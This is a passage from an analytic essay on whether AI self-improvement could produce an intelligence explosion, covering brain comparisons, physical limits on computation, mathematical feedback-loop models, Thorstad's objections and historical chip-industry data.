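The paper is five pages long, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Specialists had decades to think of those five pages and could easily have remembered them, so they lacked a way to find them. A defender of the ceiling claim can attribute the result to speed, since a fast enough search will find anything a slow one would, but whether that is a good description depends on how the model searched. Speed explains the result if the model tried a million constructions that any specialist might have tried, but if it tried only a few dozen, it was better than specialists at choosing which ones to try.

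If we call every such advantage speed, no result could count as evidence against the ceiling. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. But a proof checker can determine with certainty whether a proof is correct using little compute, while testing a new way to train an AI may take many chips for weeks.

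### Apes and people

Human evolution is the only known case of a general intelligence rising from well below the human level. A human brain is a little more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's. According to a comment on hippke's forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, gorillas have 9.1 billion neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and humans have 16.3 billion. The commenter adds that a human is much more than twice as useful economically as a gorilla.

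Part of the difference looks like hardware. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) found that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for its size. But neuron count cannot be the whole explanation, because long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as people.

Human brains are also wired differently. James Rilling and colleagues (2008) compared scans of people, chimpanzees and macaques, and found that a bundle of fibres that people use for language reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in the other two species. Human brains also keep forming connections for longer after birth, which gives experience more time to shape them.

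Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that human evolution is evidence against steeply diminishing returns. A few million years of ordinary natural selection turned an ape into a species that visits the Moon, with no sign that each further improvement had become vastly harder. He attributes much of this to better brain software. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous, so selection favours one only if the extra size is useful enough. Better algorithms would have made the extra size more useful, which could explain why our ancestors' brains kept growing while those of other apes did not.

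The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008, attributes most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture. Most of what a chimpanzee discovers is lost when it dies, while people copy one another and accumulate knowledge that no individual could have produced. On this view, a single clever AI would be unlikely to outpace everyone else, because it would be competing with the accumulated work of a whole society.

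An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) supports Hanson. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On problems that involved learning from others or reading their intentions, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. So at that age, children are much better than chimpanzees at learning from others, but not obviously better at reasoning about objects.

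An animal still needs a brain that can absorb culture. In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. She picked up many household habits but never learned to speak. A modest change in the brain may therefore have made culture possible, and culture may have produced most of the remaining differences in ability between humans and chimpanzees.

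Hanson's account fits the ceiling claim better than Yudkowsky's does, because a species might gain the ability to accumulate culture only once. But Hanson's account doesn't favour hardware. People need years of speech and practice to pass on what they know, whereas an AI system can pass everything it has learned to a copy by duplicating a file.

Differences among people also suggest that brain size is a minor factor in intelligence. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in IQ. Other physical differences, such as the speed of nerve signals, could still explain some of the rest.

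### How much better software could learn

Comparing AI systems with the brain also gives a rough idea of how much software could still improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that language models learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently" than people. It uses researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations as a person grows up, or 10¹⁵ a second for about 30 years. It then supposes that a future model, GPT-6, needs 10²⁹ operations of training to become as capable as a person. The ratio is 10⁵, or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

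Both numbers are uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power considered estimates from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which could move the ratio by a factor of 100 either way. The training figure now looks too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reported that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If 10²⁶ operations were enough to train a human-level AI, the gap would be a factor of 100.

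Another objection is that evolution did part of the brain's learning in advance. In the discussion under hippke's post, one commenter calculated that a brain uses only about 3 megawatt-hours of energy by the age of 20, so physics allows training with very little energy. Another replied that the brain starts from about 700 megabytes of DNA that took millions of years to evolve. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it does not affect the physical limit, because engineers who find a good starting point can copy it using almost no energy.

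Human learning is probably not the limit either. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) lists ways a learner might do better than a person and gives a range for each.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More experience for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
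| Better-prepared material | 3 to 300 times |
| Algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest item comes from a rule of thumb about language models, that a network makes the most efficient use of computing power when it learns from about 20 pieces of data for each of its adjustable numbers. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, counting one piece per second. By that rule, it has far too little experience for its size. But the rule may not apply to brains, since they are built differently.

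Multiplied together, the gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. The paper cuts the upper figure to 10 because some items may overlap. It then adds 2 to 6 for catching up with human learning, for a total of 6 to 16. The paper notes that much of this is guesswork and that these gains would be far larger than any yet seen.

The 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning also depend on there being no ceiling. The paper counts them as room to make an AI more capable with the same training compute, not to reach the same capability with less. Someone who accepts the ceiling claim can therefore reject most of them, leaving the 2 to 6 needed to match human learning. These figures also cover only the compute needed to train an AI, and don't show how little a trained one could run on.

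### Is the brain near the physical limit?

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. Suppose a box holds a single particle, and its being in the left or right half stands for a 0 or a 1. To erase this bit, one moves the particle to the left half wherever it started. Afterwards the box holds no trace of where the particle was, but the laws of physics never destroy such a difference completely, so it must pass into the surroundings as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the heat is at least

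E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain runs on about 20 watts. If its synapses transmit 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, each signal uses 7 million to 70 million times the Landauer minimum energy for one bit. In a 2008 paper on global risk, Yudkowsky used a similar comparison to argue that physics would allow a brain about a million times as fast as ours.

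Jacob Cannell disputed this in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong (2022). He argued that a signal at a synapse does much more than erase one bit. It works like a multiplication, which takes an ordinary digital circuit thousands of smaller steps. Each step needs many times the Landauer minimum, because at the minimum random heat would cause constant errors, and sending the results along wires takes more energy still. Cannell concluded that the brain was within about a factor of ten of the best that any conventional computer could do with the same energy. If so, an AI could not make itself vastly more powerful than a brain just by designing better hardware to run on the same 20 watts.

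Critics objected mainly to Cannell's treatment of wires. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to moving it, and the energy a wire needs depends on its design. A kilometre-long optical fibre uses thousands of times less energy per bit per metre than the wires on a chip. Cannell's side can answer that the devices at each end of a fibre are far too large to connect billions of neurons packed into a skull. His estimate is therefore better as a limit on compact machines of familiar kinds than as a law of physics.

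Even if Cannell is right, an AI doesn't have to run on 20 watts, as the brain does. One commenter on hippke's post claimed that a computer could be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain and still cost less to run than the minimum wage in many countries. That claim is too optimistic, because at ten cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost about $20 an hour. A computer 1,000 times less efficient than the brain would cost about $2 an hour.

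Energy efficiency is also weak evidence of the quality of the algorithm. A machine with perfectly efficient hardware would still waste most of its energy if it looked up words by reading the dictionary from the first page. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* points to methods that brains cannot use, such as applying one set of learned connections in many places at once.

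### The room left in chips

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 240 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. If a conventional circuit erases about a thousand bits per operation, the chip uses about five orders of magnitude more energy than the limit.

Ordinary silicon chips will probably stop well short of Landauer's limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy that such chips use to switch transistors and charge wires, and the energy they lose to leakage. Their central estimate was that the technology could become about 200 times as efficient as it was then. Newer chips have already made some of that gain. Reversible computing could in principle avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing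 information, but nobody has built a practical reversible computer.

In the post, hippke argued that such limits would probably stop self-improvement before a singularity, since making a machine twice as fast takes more than twice the energy. A commenter replied that growth has to stop at some point, but ten doublings beyond human intelligence would still be dramatic.

| Kind of improvement | Estimated room, in orders of magnitude |
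|---|---|
| Software, up to the efficiency of human learning | 2 to 6 |
| Software, from there to its effective limit | 4 to 10 more |
| Chips, up to the limit of present silicon technology | about 2 |
| Chips, up to the Landauer limit | about 5 |

The software rows measure the computing needed for training, whereas the chip rows measure energy per operation. A company can also get more computing by buying more chips and electricity, even if individual chips reach their physical limits. The software estimates are much less certain than the chip figures because no physical law determines them.

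Taken at face value, the figures leave one to fourteen orders of magnitude more room for improvement in software than in chip design. If the ceiling claim is true and only the first row counts for software, both have about the same room for improvement.

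## Mathematical models of hardware and software loops

A self-improvement loop can slow almost to a stop while most of the possible improvements remain unmade. Whether it speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to find. Several people have written equations for this. The earliest were about hardware, because chip speeds had been doubling on a regular schedule that was easy to extrapolate.

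### The first hardware models

The AI pioneer Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045. He also had a simple model of what might follow, which the philosopher Toby Ord retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose that chips double in speed every two years while people design them. AI researchers then take over the work, and their first doubling also takes two years. But they run on the chips they design, so they now think twice as fast and finish the second doubling in one year. The third takes six months, and so on:

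2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The doubling times never add up to more than four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Mathematicians call this a singularity, where a quantity passes every finite level before a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The model must stop fitting the world by that date at the latest.

The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, put the idea in terms of the world's stock of knowledge, W, and the speed of computers, V. Each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W, where e is about 2.718. While people do the research at a steady pace, W grows in step with time and V = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. If computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then

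dW/dt = V = e^W, which gives V = 1/(1 − t).

Speed doubles by t = 0.5, reaches ten times its starting value by t = 0.9, and grows without limit as t approaches 1. If chip speed was doubling every two years beforehand, one unit of time is about 2.9 years, so Moravec's singularity comes about a year earlier than Solomonoff's. This is because Moravec's researchers get faster continuously, while Solomonoff's have to finish each doubling before they benefit from it.

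Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how strong the feedback must be to produce a singularity. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x^((n+1)/n), it becomes infinite at t = n. Any exponent above 1 therefore produces a singularity, which arrives at t = 1 for an exponent of 2, t = 10 for 1.1, and t = 100 for 1.01.

Moravec also found that a singularity does not require chips to improve exponentially from one generation to the next. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The waiting times are then 2 years multiplied by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the multipliers are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

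These models assume that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last. But Ord points out that the chip industry has kept up its doublings only by using more and more labour and capital. Producing a new generation of chips also takes time, especially when it needs a new manufacturing method. If each doubling took three times as much research as the one before, but only made the researchers twice as fast, the doubling times in Solomonoff's series would be 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 years and so on, so progress would slow down even though AI was improving its own hardware the whole time.

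### The software loop

Economists who study innovation have an equation that includes this growing difficulty. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the research effort going into it, roughly the number of researchers at work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

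The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same and β is 1, the growth rate halves whenever A doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another.

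While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. Suppose A measures how efficiently an AI researcher runs, so that doubling A halves the compute each one needs. The same chips can then run twice as many, which makes E proportional to A. Writing E = kA and substituting gives

(dA/dt)/A = c A^(λ−β), with c = k^λ.

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows. The usual way to express this is r = λ/β, the returns to research, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, is steadily exponential when r equals 1, and slows when r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. The two are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, Ord's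 quantity is 1.3 while λ/β is 2. Here r always means λ/β.)

The number of chips enters this equation in the same way as the quality of the software, so hardware has no special role in it. Defending the hardware-only claim in these terms would require arguing that r is below 1 for software but that the corresponding number for hardware is above 1.

The ceiling claim does not undermine that argument, since it allows for more copies of a human-level researcher. It would matter more if the gains came from training. Chan and colleagues also consider a case where A measures how little compute it takes to train an AI to a given level, so a company with fixed chips can train a more capable AI as A rises. They then assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Someone who believes in the ceiling would reject this assumption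 above the human level. The existing estimates of r for AI research are based on training efficiency, and nobody knows how close they are to the r for the efficiency of running AIs.

### How fast the software loop might run

Chan and colleagues estimate how large E could be at the start. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. OpenAI's chips for running models can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would put the number between 2 million and 200 million.

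At today's running costs, a company could reach these numbers only by taking all these chips away from its customers, and the researchers would need other chips for their experiments. But even 1% of the central estimate is 200,000 researchers, far more than any AI company employs.

For the speed of the loop, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. These make r about 1.39. The growth rate is proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies it by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the rate at which software alone has recently been raising training efficiency. Nine doublings take

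4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. The table compares this case with two others with the same first doubling time, one with r = 1 and one with r = 0.9 (λ = 0.9 and β = 1).

| Software quality, compared with the start | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.9 |
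|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 times | 10.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| 32 times | 14.0 | 22.5 | 26.0 |
| 128 times | 16.0 | 31.5 | 39.2 |
| 512 times | 17.2 | 40.5 | 54.3 |

Progress is similar in all three cases for the first year, so early progress after automation would do little to show which one was true. Even with r = 0.9, where the loop slows down, software would become 512 times as good within five years. With r = 1.39, the model has a singularity just before the nineteenth month, because all the doublings after the ninth take about seven weeks in total.

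The λ of 1.40 in this example is surprisingly high. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way, whereas 1.40 implies that doubling their number makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If we reduce λ to 1 and β to about 0.72, r is unchanged, but each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ fell to 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would slow very slightly instead of accelerating. The underlying estimates are uncertain enough that r could be below 1 in two of the three fields.

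The starting point may be too cautious, because it assumes that progress just after full automation is no faster than it is now. If millions of AI researchers took over from thousands of people, the pace might jump at once. But the calculation also leaves out the compute bottleneck and any shortage of data. Companies were rapidly adding chips during the recent 4.5-month doublings, and some of those improvements may have depended on them.

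The equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. With an infinite E, it gives infinite progress in no time, which cannot be right because some problems have steps that people or machines must take in order. A mathematician cannot prove the last line of an argument before anyone has thought of the first. Such limits could delay an explosion, as the title of Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* says, even if r, measured from the historical record, is above 1. Economists have also tested such equations mostly on growth of a few percent a year, as Chan and colleagues note, and these calculations apply them to growth hundreds of times as fast.

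### Generation time

In the continuous version of the software loop, every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one, but real loops have delays. For example, if a microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker that amplifies its signal, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the feedback gets louder in steps. In AI research a step can be much longer. A company that finds a better training method has to spend months training a new model with it before the model can help with research.

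Ord calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time. A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, because each generation can improve the AI only by a finite amount. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, there can be no singularity, even if every generation makes the AI a million times better.

Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. A singularity happens if and only if

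T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting at 2, A reaches 8, then 2,048, then a number with more than 600 digits, but there is no singularity because the times add up to infinity. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. There is a singularity, because the times add up to a finite total while A still grows without limit. Solomonoff's model also meets both conditions, because each generation takes half as long as the one before.

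Generation times probably cannot shrink to nothing. Ord compares loops that take decades (for example, inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines), months (improving how a model is trained) and seconds (rewriting the tools around a model). The fastest loops change only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones continue. A company can shorten the slower loops by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using more efficient training methods to reach a given level sooner. Chan and colleagues report that nobody knows how far such methods can go.

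Growth could still be extremely fast if generation time had a floor. Suppose the first generation takes six months, each one takes 10% less time than the last, and every generation doubles the AI's ability. Without a floor, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. With a floor of one month, the generations reach their minimum length after 50 months. Ability then doubles twelve times a year, multiplying by 4,096 annually, until the room for improvement runs out. Ord thinks a path of this kind is plausible, with growth starting at human speed, accelerating, becoming steadily exponential at machine speed, and finally reaching a plateau.

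Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit. His model has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which Burtsev defines as

R = χa/σ.

In this formula, a is the boost that better AI gives to later research, χ is the share of that boost that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones. But if each improvement takes a time τ to feed back into research, the effects grow at a rate of at most (ln R)/τ. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the effects take at least six months to double, however many researchers there are. With R = 1.1 and the same delay, they take more than three and a half years.

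In Burtsev's basic model, extra money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI is amplifying its own development, and a loop with R just above 1 may at first look like ordinary growth. Companies also learn from one another, which can push R above 1 for a whole industry even when it is below 1 at every company. Suppose an improvement at either of two identical firms leads to 0.6 further improvements at the same firm and 0.6 at its rival. R is then 0.6 for each firm alone and 1.2 for the two together.

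### Several loops at once

A software loop that stalls on its own might keep going if hardware improves at the same time. Suppose that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies the quality of software by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, and does the same for the quality of chips. Both values of r are 0.7, so neither loop accelerates alone. But the number of AI researchers depends on the product of software quality and chip quality, so it rises by a factor of 2^1.4, or about 2.6, which is more than the doubling in effort. This is why one can add the r values of loops that run together.

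*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the general case, in which many research sectors help one another. For example, in the model, better software can make chip research more productive, and better chips can do the same for software research. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

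Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research was fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors was. It reached a singularity within six years. Such models use continuous equations with no minimum generation time, so a singularity in them could in practice be very fast exponential growth. Even so, the simulation shows that little automation outside software might be needed for such rapid growth once software research is fully automated.

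*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note from the research group Forethought, gives the group's own judgement of how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress.

| What AI improves | Forethought's estimate of r | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | about 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology only | "comfortably above 1" | about 65% |
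| Chip production only | "robustly above 1" | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | sum of the first two | about 75% |
| All three | sum of all three | about 90% |

The percentages leave out regulation and other human decisions that might slow progress. They measure confidence that r is above 1, not how far above 1 it is. Chip production gets the highest percentage because the argument for it is simple. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which already makes r equal to 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it further. For chip technology, Forethought estimates an r of perhaps 4 from the historical record, then lowers it by an unstated amount because experts think current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits.

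If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them would accelerate would be about 96%. Forethought's estimate is lower, at 90%, because the same facts could weaken several loops. For example, if extra compute adds little to intelligence, both hardware loops are weaker, and if extra intelligence does little for research, all three are.

The hardware loops are more likely to accelerate than the software loop, but they would run more slowly because they require manufacturing and construction. The value of r relates progress to research effort, so it does not account for how long each cycle takes.

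Suppose software first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 95% as long as the one before. This loop accelerates only weakly, but it completes ten doublings in about three years. Now suppose chips take two years to double at first, and faster researchers could in principle make each later doubling take half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model. If each doubling still takes at least a year because factories must be built and equipped, ten doublings take eleven years. Without that minimum, they would take about four. A hardware loop with a high r can overtake a software loop only if AI and robots also greatly speed up construction and manufacturing.

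The figures therefore give only limited support to the view that an intelligence explosion needs better hardware. By these figures, hardware is the more reliable source of acceleration over decades. But unless people first transform how they build things, only the software loop has generation times short enough for an intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad's objections

All these models extrapolate growth far beyond anything observed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has justified this extrapolation. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence and may improve quickly for a while, but he objects to the claim that its growth would keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary and thinks it needs much stronger evidence than the fact that physics permits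 it.

Human population shows how such extrapolations can fail. In Forethought's figures, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, which is the pattern an r above 1 produces. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the curve and found that population would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Forethought similarly concludes that accelerating growth is always just one part of an S-shaped curve. The disagreement is about how much growth happens before the curve bends, which for population was five doublings.

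Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch, whether humans or AI do the fishing. He is right, but the models already include this effect as β. The software loop accelerates only if the growing number of AI researchers outweighs it, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth include diminishing returns. His objection is stronger against the assumption that β will stay the same through dozens of doublings.

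He also points to bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leaves the last tenth unchanged, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. This argument works well against a singularity but less well against an intelligence explosion, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. Ord likewise argues that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because it could be too fast for society to handle. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model, provided that automation spreads fast enough to the remaining tasks. That condition is uncertain, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

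Physical limits must eventually stop every loop, which is another of Thorstad's objections. His examples are mostly about chips. Transistors are already only about ten times the width of an atom, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These examples are a stronger objection to Solomonoff's loop than to one that improves software on existing chips, although software must also have some limit.

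Thorstad's most original objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

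Ord's discussion of measurement suggests a reply to Thorstad's examples from games. Researchers rate chess programs on the Elo scale, on which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and neither scale is obviously the correct one. Thorstad's other examples do not use Elo, so this reply does not apply to them.

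A second reply is that the software loop requires growth in the amount of research, not growth in intelligence in proportion to compute. More efficient software can increase the amount of research by running more copies of AI researchers, without making any of them cleverer. Thorstad's point is a stronger objection to the assumption that better training raises research ability in proportion, which Chan and colleagues also doubt. Many mediocre researchers may also be no substitute for one genius. If so, extra copies would add less than the model assumes, and any rise in quality would add more.

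Thorstad also examines two well-known arguments for explosive growth. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The example also conflates general intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

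Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a model in which improvement gets easier as the AI gets smarter, and its intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom based this on supposing that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort was not constant, since Thorstad cites an estimate that doubling the capacity of chips took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Chan and colleagues avoid this mistake by using an equation that separates growth in effort from growth in its results.

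The objection that one moment in history cannot show what happens later also applies to their estimate. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the loop's entire future course, so no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out a singularity. But an intelligence explosion requires much less than a singularity. In the example with r = 1.39, nine doublings are enough to fit a year of progress into five weeks, even if r falls below 1 immediately afterwards.

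## Historical measurements of chips and their production

The record of measured progress in chips covers about fifty years, much longer than the record for AI software. That is long enough to estimate r for chip research and to see how long each cycle of a hardware loop takes.

### Measuring a chip

The usual measure of an AI chip is how many arithmetic operations it can do in a second. Manufacturers publish the peak figure, but real programs run more slowly because a chip often has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips.

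The peak also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which made chips about four to eight times as fast, and there is little or no room to go lower. Developers first had to work out how to make AI run well with such imprecise numbers, so some of the apparent progress in hardware depended on progress in software.

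Buyers care most about computing per dollar. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip did 17 times as much computing per dollar. Computing per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. Epoch AI finds a faster rise of 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over that period, computing per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

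### What Moore's law cost

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. The number of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's computing, kept roughly to that schedule for decades, a pattern now called Moore's law.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured how much research it took to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. It calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the wage of a highly skilled worker. By 2014, the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep up the same rate of doubling.

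This gives an estimate of r. An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings of research effort. Over the same 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times, so

r ≈ 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5.

The definition of r uses cumulative effort, but when annual effort grows steadily, cumulative effort doubles as often as annual effort does. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the result as a fivefold increase in computing power for each doubling of investment. This greatly understates the result, which is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

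As Thorstad says, ideas for better chips became much harder to find. But r was still far above 1, because research effort growing by only about 7% a year was enough to sustain growth of about 41% a year in the number of transistors.

An r of 5 counts everything the industry spent on research, including equipment and materials that AI researchers could not replace. Forethought assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of these inputs, which lowers r to about 3. It then doubles r to 6, because better chips would also let companies train more capable AI, and cuts it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. Someone who accepts the ceiling claim would reject the doubling above the human level. Without it, the same one-third cut would take r from 3 to 2, which is still enough for acceleration. All these figures come from a period when engineers could keep shrinking transistors,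 which is becoming harder.

### More chips and better chips

The computing power available for AI has grown much faster than Moore's law, mainly because companies have spent more on it. Epoch AI's sales data make it possible to separate the effect of this spending from the increase in computing power per dollar.

| | First quarter of 2023 | Last quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars | $3.8 billion | $60 billion | 16 times |
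| Computing per dollar (trillion bit-operations a second) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 2.5 times |
| Computing power sold, in H100 chips | about 130,000 | about 5.4 million | 40 times |

Spending accounts for four of the 5.3 doublings. The split is more even if one counts chips instead of dollars, because newer chips are both more powerful and more expensive. Bond's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's report that uses Epoch AI's data, finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips in each one and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year.

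Growth in sales of computing power has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the amount sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity to run AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The two can grow at different rates because a model has to read its stored numbers from memory repeatedly as it writes, so faster memory and better connections between chips can matter more than faster arithmetic. If AI agents were doing all AI research, hardware alone would have more than quadrupled their number in that year. Epoch AI expects this growth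 to slow.

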